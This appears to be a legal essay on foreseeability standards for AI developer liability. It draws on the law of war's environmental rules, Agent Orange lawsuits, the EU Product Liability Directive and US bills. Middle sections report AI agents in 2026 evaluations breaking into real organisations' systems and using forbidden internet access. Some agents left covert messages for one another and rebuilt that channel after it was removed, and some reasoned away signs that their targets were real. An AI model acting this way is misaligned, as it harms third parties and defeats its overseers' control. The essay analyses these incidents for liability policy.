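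An agent that stole $20 from each of 60 million people would take $1.2 billion, but neither SB 53 nor the ARCH Act clearly covers this. SB 53 counts the "loss of" property, but a court might treat the thefts as millions of incidents instead of one. The ARCH Act adds up losses over a year, but it refers to "damage to property", and stealing money may not count as damage.

Some harms have no death toll or market price. A model might help a government watch its citizens, or spread convincing lies during an election. If someone used a model to design an organism that wiped out a wild species, it might kill no people and destroy no one's property, so the harm could fall outside every figure in the table. Article 35(3) of the Protocol protects the environment whether or not people suffer. A legislature that replaced the three adjectives with numbers of victims and dollars would lose that protection.

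The Protocol's drafters also considered future generations. Murphy and colleagues report that "population" in Article 55 can mean the population "of today or that of tomorrow". An AI law could similarly count illness that appears only after many years, if someone could have foreseen it.

Legislators could cover more of these harms by adding categories of harm without numerical thresholds, as the ARCH Act does for infrastructure. Courts would then have to decide when a disruption is "significant" or its effect "debilitating", and developers would face the kind of uncertainty that commanders face over the Protocol's adjectives. That uncertainty is tolerable in a duty to investigate and report, but more troubling in a flat ban, because a company that misjudges the word may needlessly withhold a useful model.

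Ordinary negligence law has no minimum size of harm. The families of the 95 people could sue even if a statute on catastrophes did not cover them, but each family would have to prove that carelessness caused that particular death. The 60 million victims of theft would have a harder time, since courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss and few people would hire a lawyer over $20. Perhaps nobody would have a right to sue over the extinct species.

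## Whose knowledge counts

A commander who wants to know how an attack will affect a river usually has to ask someone else, but an AI developer can test its own model. A liability rule can therefore change how much the developer finds out.

A rule of actual knowledge protects a company that never runs a test. An expectation standard removes that protection by basing liability on what a reasonably informed developer could have known. But victims still have to prove in court what such a developer could have known, and their best evidence is often the company's own test results, which don't exist if the company ran no tests.

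### The price of looking

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If the flaw is there and nobody removes it, there is a 5% chance that it will cause $1 billion of harm. Testing for it costs $2 million and removing it costs another $20 million. A developer that tests can expect to spend

$2 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $6 million

A developer that does not test exposes other people to an expected loss of

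0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $10 million

Testing is worthwhile for society, but whether the developer gains from it depends on the rule.

| Liability rule | Developer tests and fixes | Developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for what it knew | $6 million | $0 |
| Liable for what it could have known, and victims always prove it | $6 million | $10 million |
| The same rule, but victims prove it half the time | $6 million | $5 million |
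| The same, with double damages for failing to test | $6 million | $10 million |

The objective rule encourages testing only if the victims of an untested model would win more than 60% of their cases. Below that figure, the developer saves money by not testing, even though ignorance is formally no defense.

Ramakrishnan thinks AI companies face this incentive in practice. Test results can help a claimant prove that a model caused an injury. They can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. The company can cite its testing as proof of care, but the same records give the claimant's lawyers more to attack. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, where such a regime matters more because society depends on developers to discover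 how their models might escape control or help someone build a biological weapon.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial cure at most. The company would be liable whatever it knew, but evidence of culpable knowledge would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused their losses. If they could prove this only half the time without the company's tests, the developer in the example would again expect to pay $5 million, and ignorance would again be cheaper.

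### Making it worthwhile to look

The most direct remedy is Ramakrishnan's preferred one, a legal duty to investigate. Companies that don't test would face penalties whether or not anyone is hurt. A court could also presume that a missing test would have revealed the danger, which would raise the victims' chance of winning. But both ideas depend on someone specifying the tests. A company can run a feeble version of a required test, and nobody can require a test for an unforeseen danger.

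Outside evaluators would help with the first difficulty if they are independent. They now need developers' permission to study the models, so they have a strong reason not to offend them. After its models broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR can see a wide range of records and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. These are generous terms, but Anthropic was free to refuse them. A legal right of access would let an evaluator publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next project.

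Legislators could instead protect test results from use in lawsuits. American law has precedents. Congress bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, and federal courts do not let them cite later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. Hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations in confidence, although courts can still obtain the patients' medical records.

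Such a broad protection would be a mistake for AI. In the example, a developer that finds the flaw and removes it has little to hide. The protection would be most valuable to a developer that found the flaw and released the model anyway, which least deserves it. The case for protecting investigations of past harm is better, since the company cannot undo the harm and may prefer not to know about it. A legislature could follow the hospital model by protecting the analysis a company sends to a regulator while leaving its raw test records and its reasons for releasing the model open to the victims.

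### The European rule

The European Union already has an objective test of knowledge for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 version for products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) or some kinds of damage to property or data, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

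Article 11 includes a "development risk" defence. To escape liability, the manufacturer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. The 1985 directive considered only the knowledge that existed when the product entered circulation. The new directive also considers knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates still has control. A developer that can still update its model must therefore keep up with the research.

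The leading case on what knowledge counts is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997. Britain had adopted the defence in its own words, excusing a producer if producers of similar goods could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this made the defence depend on what reasonable firms do. The court dismissed the complaint because no British court had applied the words in a way that conflicted with the directive. But it explained that the test is the most advanced knowledge in existence, not an industry's usual practice. The law presumes that the producer had that knowledge if it was accessible when the product entered circulation.

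Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility by comparing a study published by an American researcher in an international English-language journal with one published by an academic in Manchuria in a local Chinese-language journal. A European producer should know about the first but might be excused for missing the second. Tesauro also suggested that a single expert's warning can make a risk foreseeable. This test is stricter than averaging the experts' estimates, and the court did not expressly adopt it.

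Under this rule, a developer does not gain a defence by skipping a test that specialists already know how to run, if that test could have revealed the defect. But if one developer invents a better test and never publishes it, its competitors can still argue that the knowledge was inaccessible to them. Since a few companies do much of the most advanced work on AI, their decisions about what to publish partly determine what other developers are legally expected to know.

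The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, which helps when the company never created the evidence.

The defence does not cover a known danger that the manufacturer cannot detect in a particular item, according to *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but at first had no test to tell which. The judge still held them liable. AI developers are in a similar position if they know that their models sometimes ignore limits but cannot predict when.

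The directive would not cover every AI catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not recover the cost of repairing its network, although its injured patients might be able to claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and models that escape during testing, before the developer has put them on the market or into service.

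### Beginners in a biology laboratory

An objective test assumes that well-informed people can roughly foresee what a model will enable its users to do. In a recent biology experiment, such people overestimated it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

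The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

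Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

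In mid-2025, a developer that consulted these forecasters would have expected its model to more than double a beginner's chance of success. After the trial, it could reasonably expect a much smaller effect from the same model. New knowledge can therefore reduce the harm that "may be expected", just as the aircraft measurements over Kuwait reduced the amount of global cooling forecast.

This should not reassure a developer much when releasing a model in December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, better tools and more skilled users could do more. The trial also took eight weeks, so a developer could hardly repeat it before every release. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Joint funding spreads the cost, and a published result about several companies' models does not single out the company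 that paid for the test.

### What the companies knew before the incidents of 2026

In cybersecurity, by contrast, the developers' own records contained warnings. The two best-documented examples come from tests in which models had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

By July 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic did not notice at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and identified three incidents the next day. The two victims it had reached had not detected the intrusions either.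 In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

Under a rule of actual knowledge, Anthropic could have said until late July that it knew nothing, even though it had held records of one intrusion since January. A court applying an objective test would treat those records as available information and ask why nobody had taken the ordinary precaution of checking the connection. Anthropic itself says that steps such as checking internet access beforehand, monitoring the tests live and reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

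The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. In September, Anthropic reported that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company had described milder forms of both tendencies when it released earlier models, but its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

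Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion. The Post Office was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could have expected that a model with hacking skills, a difficult target and an open connection might attack the wrong computer, even if it could not have predicted how the model would justify the attack.

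OpenAI had more specific warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that agents meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal server in May. Late that month, one of the company's teams saw an agent using this message board and saw forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the server. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents rebuilt the message board within days and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

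OpenAI's account does not settle whether it should have acted sooner. The company writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report from the same day, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), uses "could have" instead. "Should have" is close to an admission of carelessness, while "could have" may mean only that the signals look clearer now. OpenAI also calculates that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But that system includes lessons from the attack, so the monitors available in July might not have done as well.

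A court would also have to decide whether the team's knowledge in May was the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a bank's different employees knew. Other courts have been more cautious, especially where a crime requires intent. The question matters less under an expectation standard, because a reasonably informed developer would pass reports of forbidden internet access to the people responsible for security. An actual-knowledge rule that counts only what senior managers know would reward a company for keeping bad news from them.

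Outsiders had some warning too. Ramakrishnan quotes a METR report of May 2026 in which developers described models that circumvented constraints and took "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. None of the agents on it effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident listed, but the list can include only incidents that companies report or somebody else discovers.

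### Whether the companies looked away

The companies' candour is evidence against the prediction that liability will keep them silent. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents. It also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the incident it considers most worrying, and that one version had extra training in respecting limits. Anthropic chose the other, which its employees found more usable although it scored slightly worse on safety tests. It now calls removing the training a mistake, an admission that would be very useful to a claimant.

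This evidence is limited, because the known victims were few and their losses small compared with a catastrophe. Outsiders also forced some of the disclosures. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. An outside report revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, and the company then confirmed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category.

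According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared. These reasons may explain why it made no separate announcement, but the similarity would also make it hard to argue that the behaviour was unexpected.

OpenAI then began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework, starting with six in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If the company had not yet found such incidents, bringing them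 to light sooner would have required a duty to search for incidents, as well as a duty to report known ones.

### When a repeat is no longer a surprise

In the ICRC's view, armies must use current knowledge, so the environmental ban covers more damage as science advances. An expectation standard for AI would likewise become stricter after each published incident, even for companies that were not involved.

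An accidental intrusion in January 2026 was arguably hard to foresee. After 21 July, every developer that ran similar tests knew, or should have known, that agents could break out and attack third parties. From 31 August, developers could also read the precautions that Anthropic now asks outside testers to take. These precautions include confirming that the test environment is sealed, checking that the task can be solved, stating which targets are off limits and monitoring the model in real time. A company that ignored this advice and had a similar accident in December could not plausibly call the accident unexpected.

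To measure how likely a repeat might be, Anthropic recreated the conditions of its own incidents in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and that the newer models did harm only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was not real. The true rate could be much lower. But a developer with these figures would have to treat an attack as a serious possibility if it gave such a model an impossible task and an open connection.

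These results make misbehaviour foreseeable, but not necessarily a catastrophe. None of the published incidents came close to the damage thresholds in the Protocol or the American AI bills. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that showed today's models could escape human control. After a disaster, a claimant could cite that warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. But if "expected" means probable, the claimant would also need evidence that the release was likely to cause harm on that scale, and the incidents of 2026 do not provide it.

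## Whether a rule for states at war can reach a private company

Articles 35(3) and 55 bind those who wage war. If an army repeated the Vietnam spraying today, the rules would apply to the army and its government, but not to the company that made the herbicide. The largest gap in the comparison is that many AI developers are in that company's position, since they supply a system and other people decide how to use it.

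### Who answers for a breach

Article 91 requires compensation from "a Party to the conflict", which normally means a state. It follows a similar clause in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. National courts have generally read such clauses as giving rights to the injured state rather than to injured people. In 2006, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by victims of NATO's 1999 bombing of a bridge at Varvarin, in Serbia.

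The Protocol's criminal rules do not extend the environmental standard to private companies. When someone commits a grave breach, every party to the treaty must search for the suspect and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. Damage to the environment as such is not a grave breach, so the parties need not do this for an officer who breaks only Article 35(3), let alone for the officer's suppliers. The duty to review weapons under Article 36 also falls on the state.

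A developer is more comparable to a state at war when it runs its own agents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had built the system and set it to work, so it was closer to a state at war than to an arms manufacturer. A rule for AI modelled on Article 91, which holds a state responsible even for soldiers who disobey orders, would make a company responsible for its agents when they exceed their instructions. The comparison is weaker when a developer sells access to a model or publishes its weights.

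### The Vietnamese claimants in the American courts

In 2004 an association of Vietnamese victims and a group of individuals sued Dow, Monsanto and other makers of Agent Orange in a federal court in New York. They alleged miscarriages, birth defects and cancers, and sought damages and a clean-up of the land. Sebok (2005), in *A Brooklyn Federal Court Dismisses a Class Action Suit By Vietnamese Victims*, called the suit novel and potentially massive. Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed it in March 2005. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the dismissal in *Vietnam Association for Victims of Agent Orange/Dioxin v. Dow Chemical Co* (2008). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool, a website that tracks petitions to the Court.

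The claimants relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over wrongs that violate international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had limited such claims to rules that the civilised world accepts and that are about as well defined as the eighteenth-century ban on piracy. The claimants could not invoke the Protocol, because the last spraying mission took place in January 1971, six years before states adopted the treaty. They therefore used older rules against poisoned weapons and unnecessary suffering.

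The appeals judges held that these rules did not clearly cover a substance that was "only secondarily, and not intentionally, harmful to humans". The claimants did not allege that the military had meant to poison anyone. Under an expectation standard, they could have argued that the harm to people was foreseeable, whatever the purpose of the spraying.

The claimants might still have lost. The judges also found the rules on unnecessary suffering too indefinite, and the claimants' own expert conceded that words such as "disproportionate" lead to case-by-case balancing. The Protocol's ban involves no balancing, but "widespread, long-term and severe" is also imprecise, and the United States denies that the ban is customary law. A similar suit over spraying today would therefore face two of the same objections.

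Whether a company can violate international law remained unsettled. Weinstein had ruled that it could, and that acting for the government was no defence to a claim under international law. The Second Circuit did not need to decide either point. Ten years later, in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Supreme Court barred suits against foreign corporations under the statute.

Courts have more readily held individual suppliers liable when they knew what their goods were for. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied Zyklon B, the gas used in Nazi extermination camps. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government an ingredient of mustard gas. These cases show that the law of war can apply to a weapon's supplier, but the convictions depended on what the suppliers knew, so they don't support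 holding a supplier liable for what it merely should have expected.

### What the manufacturers knew

The Vietnamese claimants also sued under ordinary American tort law, where foreseeability would have mattered. Those claims failed because of the government contractor defence, which protects companies that supply what the government has ordered.

The Supreme Court set three conditions for the government contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the product must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Without the last condition, a supplier could protect its contract and its immunity by not disclosing such dangers.

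The Second Circuit examined what the companies knew in a companion ruling, issued the same day, on similar claims by American veterans. The companies knew that making 2,4,5-T, one of Agent Orange's two ingredients, produced traces of the poison dioxin. Their documents mostly concerned factory workers, who risked liver damage and chloracne, a severe skin disease. At least two American manufacturers had already seen outbreaks of chloracne. In June 1965 a Dow scientist wrote that the impurities could carry over into the finished ingredient.

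The veterans alleged that the companies could have made a much cleaner herbicide with a slower, lower-temperature process developed by the German firm Boehringer. Dow adopted that process, or something like it, while the government was still buying Agent Orange. The judges accepted that a jury might find the companies could have used the process and still met their contracts.

The companies still won. At a meeting in April 1963, officials had reviewed the toxicity of the ingredients and concluded that field use posed no health hazard. The government then kept ordering the same product, which the judges treated as approval of the product with its dioxin. The judges required suppliers to warn the military only of known dangers serious enough to influence its decision. They found no evidence that the companies had hidden such a danger, although they acknowledged that some company staff may have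 known things that the military did not.

That duty depends on what the supplier actually knew, so a company that never studied its product would have had nothing to disclose. An objective test would have depended on what a well-informed chemical company could have expected when aircraft sprayed an inhabited country with a product that had injured factory workers. What such a company could have expected probably changed during the war. In June 1966 a government study found evidence of birth defects in mice, but the public did not learn of it until October 1969. The military suspended the use of Agent Orange six months later. In 1962 a manufacturer could plausibly have said that it did not expect birth defects, but that would have been much less plausible once the study was public.

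Most veterans with claims had already received something. In 1984 the companies settled an earlier class action, which did not include the Vietnamese victims, for $180 million. The settlement fund eventually distributed about $330 million to some 291,000 people. The appeals court that approved the settlement said that even $180 million was only "nuisance value" because the claims were weak.

The contractor defence would rarely protect a developer that releases a model to the public, since no government has specified the model or chosen to accept its risks. It matters more for military models. The judges considered Agent Orange a tailored product partly because its 2,4,5-T was more than 90% pure, while commercial versions did not exceed 55%. An army that buys an ordinary commercial model has not shaped its design in a comparable way. But if the army tests the model, discovers a dangerous flaw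 and orders it again unchanged, the developer could argue that the army has approved the flaw.

### Tran To Nga and the Korean veterans

Tran To Nga, a French-Vietnamese former journalist who says that American aircraft sprayed her with herbicide in 1966, sued the manufacturers in France in 2014. In May 2021 a court in Évry held the claim inadmissible because the companies had acted on the orders and on behalf of the United States. A foreign state is immune from suit over its sovereign acts, and the court extended this immunity to the companies. The Paris Court of Appeal agreed on 22 August 2024, and Tran's lawyers said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court.

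Tran's lawyers argued that the companies had bid for the contracts freely and had chosen how to make the herbicide. As the American judges had noted, the contracts did not specify a manufacturing process, and the companies admitted that no contractual duty governed toxicity. It is hard to see why a state's immunity should cover a choice the state left to its supplier.

In 2013 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld compensation from Dow and Monsanto for 39 Korean veterans with chloracne. Thousands of other veterans lost because they could not prove that the herbicide had caused their illnesses. Those with chloracne could show both foreseeability and causation, because it was the disease the companies had known about and the one doctors could most easily trace to dioxin.

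### Compensation after the Gulf War

The United Nations avoided most of these difficulties after the Gulf War of 1990–1991. Security Council Resolution 687 based Iraq's liability on its unlawful invasion of Kuwait, so governments seeking compensation did not have to prove a breach of Article 35 or 55, or show that the damage met the Protocol's threshold.

The UN Compensation Commission, which decided the claims, had paid out about $52.4 billion by the time it finished in January 2022. The money came from a levy on Iraq's oil exports, initially 30% of the revenue. The Commission awarded about $5.3 billion for environmental damage and related harm to public health, about 6% of the $85 billion governments had requested. Much of that $5.3 billion paid for cleaning up oil in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

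The Commission accepted some long causal chains. *Strengthening the International Law Commission’s newly adopted draft principles* (2019), a briefing by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), describes a claim by Jordan. Livestock brought by refugees overgrazed a fragile dryland, destroying in weeks or months shrubs that take decades to grow. Jordan received about $160 million for its rangelands. Iraq also had to pay for damage from military operations by either side, including bombing by coalition forces.

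Iraq was liable for the direct consequences of one unlawful decision, the invasion, without a separate inquiry into whether it could have expected each of them. An AI law could similarly require a company that released a model in defiance of a lawful order to pay compensation for the direct harm. Victims would have to prove only the violation and the causal link. This would not help victims of a lawful release, which is the more common case.

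No supplier paid into the fund. The arrangement also depended on agreement in the Security Council, a defeated state and a steady income to tax, and few victims of war have had all three.

Each disaster led to new law, but too late to help its victims. The Protocol followed the Vietnam spraying, and Koppe argues that the oil fires and spills of 1991 produced three new customary rules, including a general duty of care for the environment. The Agent Orange claimants lost partly because no sufficiently clear rule existed when the spraying took place. If AI legislators wait for a catastrophe before choosing a standard, its victims may also have no clear rule on which to base their claims.

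### The 2022 principles on companies

The International Law Commission has since addressed companies directly. In 2022 it adopted 27 principles on protecting the environment in relation to armed conflicts. Principle 13 repeats the Protocol's ban on methods of warfare that "may be expected" to cause the prohibited damage, and Principles 10 and 11 concern business.

Under Principle 10, states should take measures to ensure that companies based in their territory exercise due diligence to protect the environment, including human health, when acting in an area affected by armed conflict. Under Principle 11, states should ensure that such companies can be held liable for harm they cause there. A parent company should also be liable for harm by a subsidiary it controls in practice, and victims should have effective remedies.

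These principles are recommendations to states, and mostly concern mining, oil and other businesses working in war zones. CEOBS welcomed the 2019 drafts, but regretted that the Commission decided against a separate principle on the environmental effects of weapons. A chemical company that operates only in Michigan is not "acting in" a war zone, so Principle 10 would probably not cover it. Principle 11 may fit better, because it depends on where the harm occurs, although the company could still argue that the army caused the harm.

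Principle 11 does not specify a grade of fault, so a state could satisfy it with negligence or strict liability, and perhaps even with a rule that holds only reckless companies liable. The Commission therefore put an expectation standard for armies and liability for companies in the same document but did not connect the two. The document still shows that international lawyers see no contradiction in regulating a state's conduct in war and asking the state to regulate its companies. An AI statute would work the same way, since a legislature can write an expectation standard into national law and apply it directly to a developer.

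### Proving that the model made a difference

Even if the rule applies to developers, a victim normally still has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's wrongful conduct. This is difficult when an attacker had other sources of help.

Suppose an attacker would succeed 10% of the time without a particular model and 15% of the time with it. If an attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is

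(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject the claim. More generally, if a model multiplies the chance of success by *r*, the chance that it made the difference is (*r* − 1)/*r*, which exceeds one half only when *r* is greater than 2. The laboratory trial with biology novices found a factor of about 1.4, which gives a chance of about 29%.

This arithmetic assumes that the court has only statistics, but records of the attacker's conversations might show that the model supplied a step the attacker had repeatedly failed to work out. It also assumes that the model never made an attack less likely to succeed. Case-by-case proof has a further weakness, because the developer could win all 300 cases arising from 300 successful attacks of this kind, even though the model would have been responsible for about 100 of them.

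Victims may not know which model an attacker used. Some veterans who opted out of the 1984 Agent Orange settlement lost partly because they could not prove which company's herbicide had reached them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem and let victims of a drug recover from its makers according to their market shares. That solution suited a drug that every company made to the same formula, but it would be unfair to AI developers whose models had much stronger safeguards than their competitors'.

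### When someone else's act breaks the chain

A developer can also argue that somebody else's decision was the real cause. Courts used to be receptive to this argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car and exploded when a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no duty to anticipate a crime.

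Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another person's act does not excuse a defendant who was careless because that act was likely, even if the act is a crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door open can still be liable for what a burglar steals.

If a developer carelessly releases a model that will help amateurs make biological weapons, a terrorist who uses it for that purpose does not break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. But if a kidnapper uses the same model to translate a ransom note, the developer's carelessness about biology is unconnected to the harm.

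Courts have decided few such cases about AI, so the table applies these general principles to the people and systems that may stand between a developer and a victim.

| Who or what acts after the developer | The developer probably remains liable if | The chain probably breaks if |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer, meaning a business that offers the model in its own product | It uses the model as the developer intended, or makes a predictable mistake | It knowingly overrides a clear and adequate warning |
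| A user who misuses the model | The misuse is what reasonable safeguards should have prevented | The misuse is of a kind that no careful developer would have guarded against |
| Someone who modifies a published model | The change was predictable, such as cheap retraining that removes refusals | The dangerous ability comes mainly from the modifier's own work |
| The model, acting without instructions | Its behaviour is of a kind that the developer should have foreseen | An outsider takes control of it in a way that nobody could have foreseen |

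Holding the developer liable need not release other parties from liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, requires the developer's carelessness to be "a proximate cause" of the harm, so there can be other causes too. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could also be liable under the Act for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer could be sued and was solvent. This is sensible where the fault lies in the model, because small businesses that deploy a model can rarely inspect it.

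Under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, an AI model's developer counts as its manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model, according to the institute's summary (2026). Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is a substantial change but a foreseeable one, because developers know that people do this, so the original developer would remain liable. The institute's separate ARCH Act also makes foreseeability the test for published weights.

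### Whether developers should answer for misuse

Some federal proposals conflict with this approach. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" policy framework under which developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Senator Hawley disagrees, and Roll Call reports that his call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

A reasonable argument for protecting developers is that they cannot supervise every customer. We do not normally make a kitchen-knife manufacturer pay for a stabbing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to treat social media companies as accomplices in a terrorist attack merely because they had offered the same services to terrorists as to everyone else.

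But *Taamneh* concerned liability for aiding someone else's wrong, which requires conscious and culpable help, whereas a negligence claim concerns the developer's own failure to take care. The comparison with a knife is also imperfect, because a knife maker can do little to prevent stabbings, while a developer can test its model and refuse some requests. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A blanket exemption would weaken deterrence further and protect a developer even when it had predicted the misuse from its own tests.

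### When the model acts on its own

Autonomous agents raise the opposite worry, that there may be nobody else to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that commits a crime to achieve a lawful goal set by its user. The agent might hire people for the physical work through an online labour platform such as RentAHuman, which already lets agents advertise tasks. A worker could unknowingly carry out one harmless-looking step of the crime.

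Krook argues that under existing criminal law, the worker and the user may both lack intent, and software cannot have a guilty mind. The developer may say it could not have predicted the act. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook would fill this gap partly with strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

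The gap is smaller in civil law. An innocent worker carrying out an errand does not normally break the causal chain, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so its choices cannot replace the developer's responsibility. Even a real person's free choice does not always break the chain. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night while their supervisors slept and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that the Home Office could be liable because the damage was the likely result of failing to control them. A company whose agents escape from a test environment is in a similar position, and it has less excuse because it made the agents.

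Unpredictability is a poor defence where the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as hacking by AI agents now is. Even for a new kind of harm, the Frontier AI Products Liability Act would bar a developer from arguing in its defence that the model "acted on its own". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that many scholars still consider existing liability law inadequate because AI is opaque and unpredictable, and attributes this view to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

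### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft is meant to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that the suits would be for damages.

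Third parties need this help more than customers do. A customer may have a contract with the developer, while a stranger whose computers an AI agent has attacked usually has to rely on tort law, which limits claims for purely financial loss. Making such tort suits easier would bring AI law closer to the Protocol's concern for people who take no part in the fighting.

A statute about AI agents might not cover every way a developer's system can contribute to harm. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the harm fits the CLAIM Act's stated purpose, but if a criminal breaks in using a chatbot's instructions, the developer can argue that its system only gave advice. The patients would be in the same danger either way, and the developer might have foreseen both attacks from the same test.
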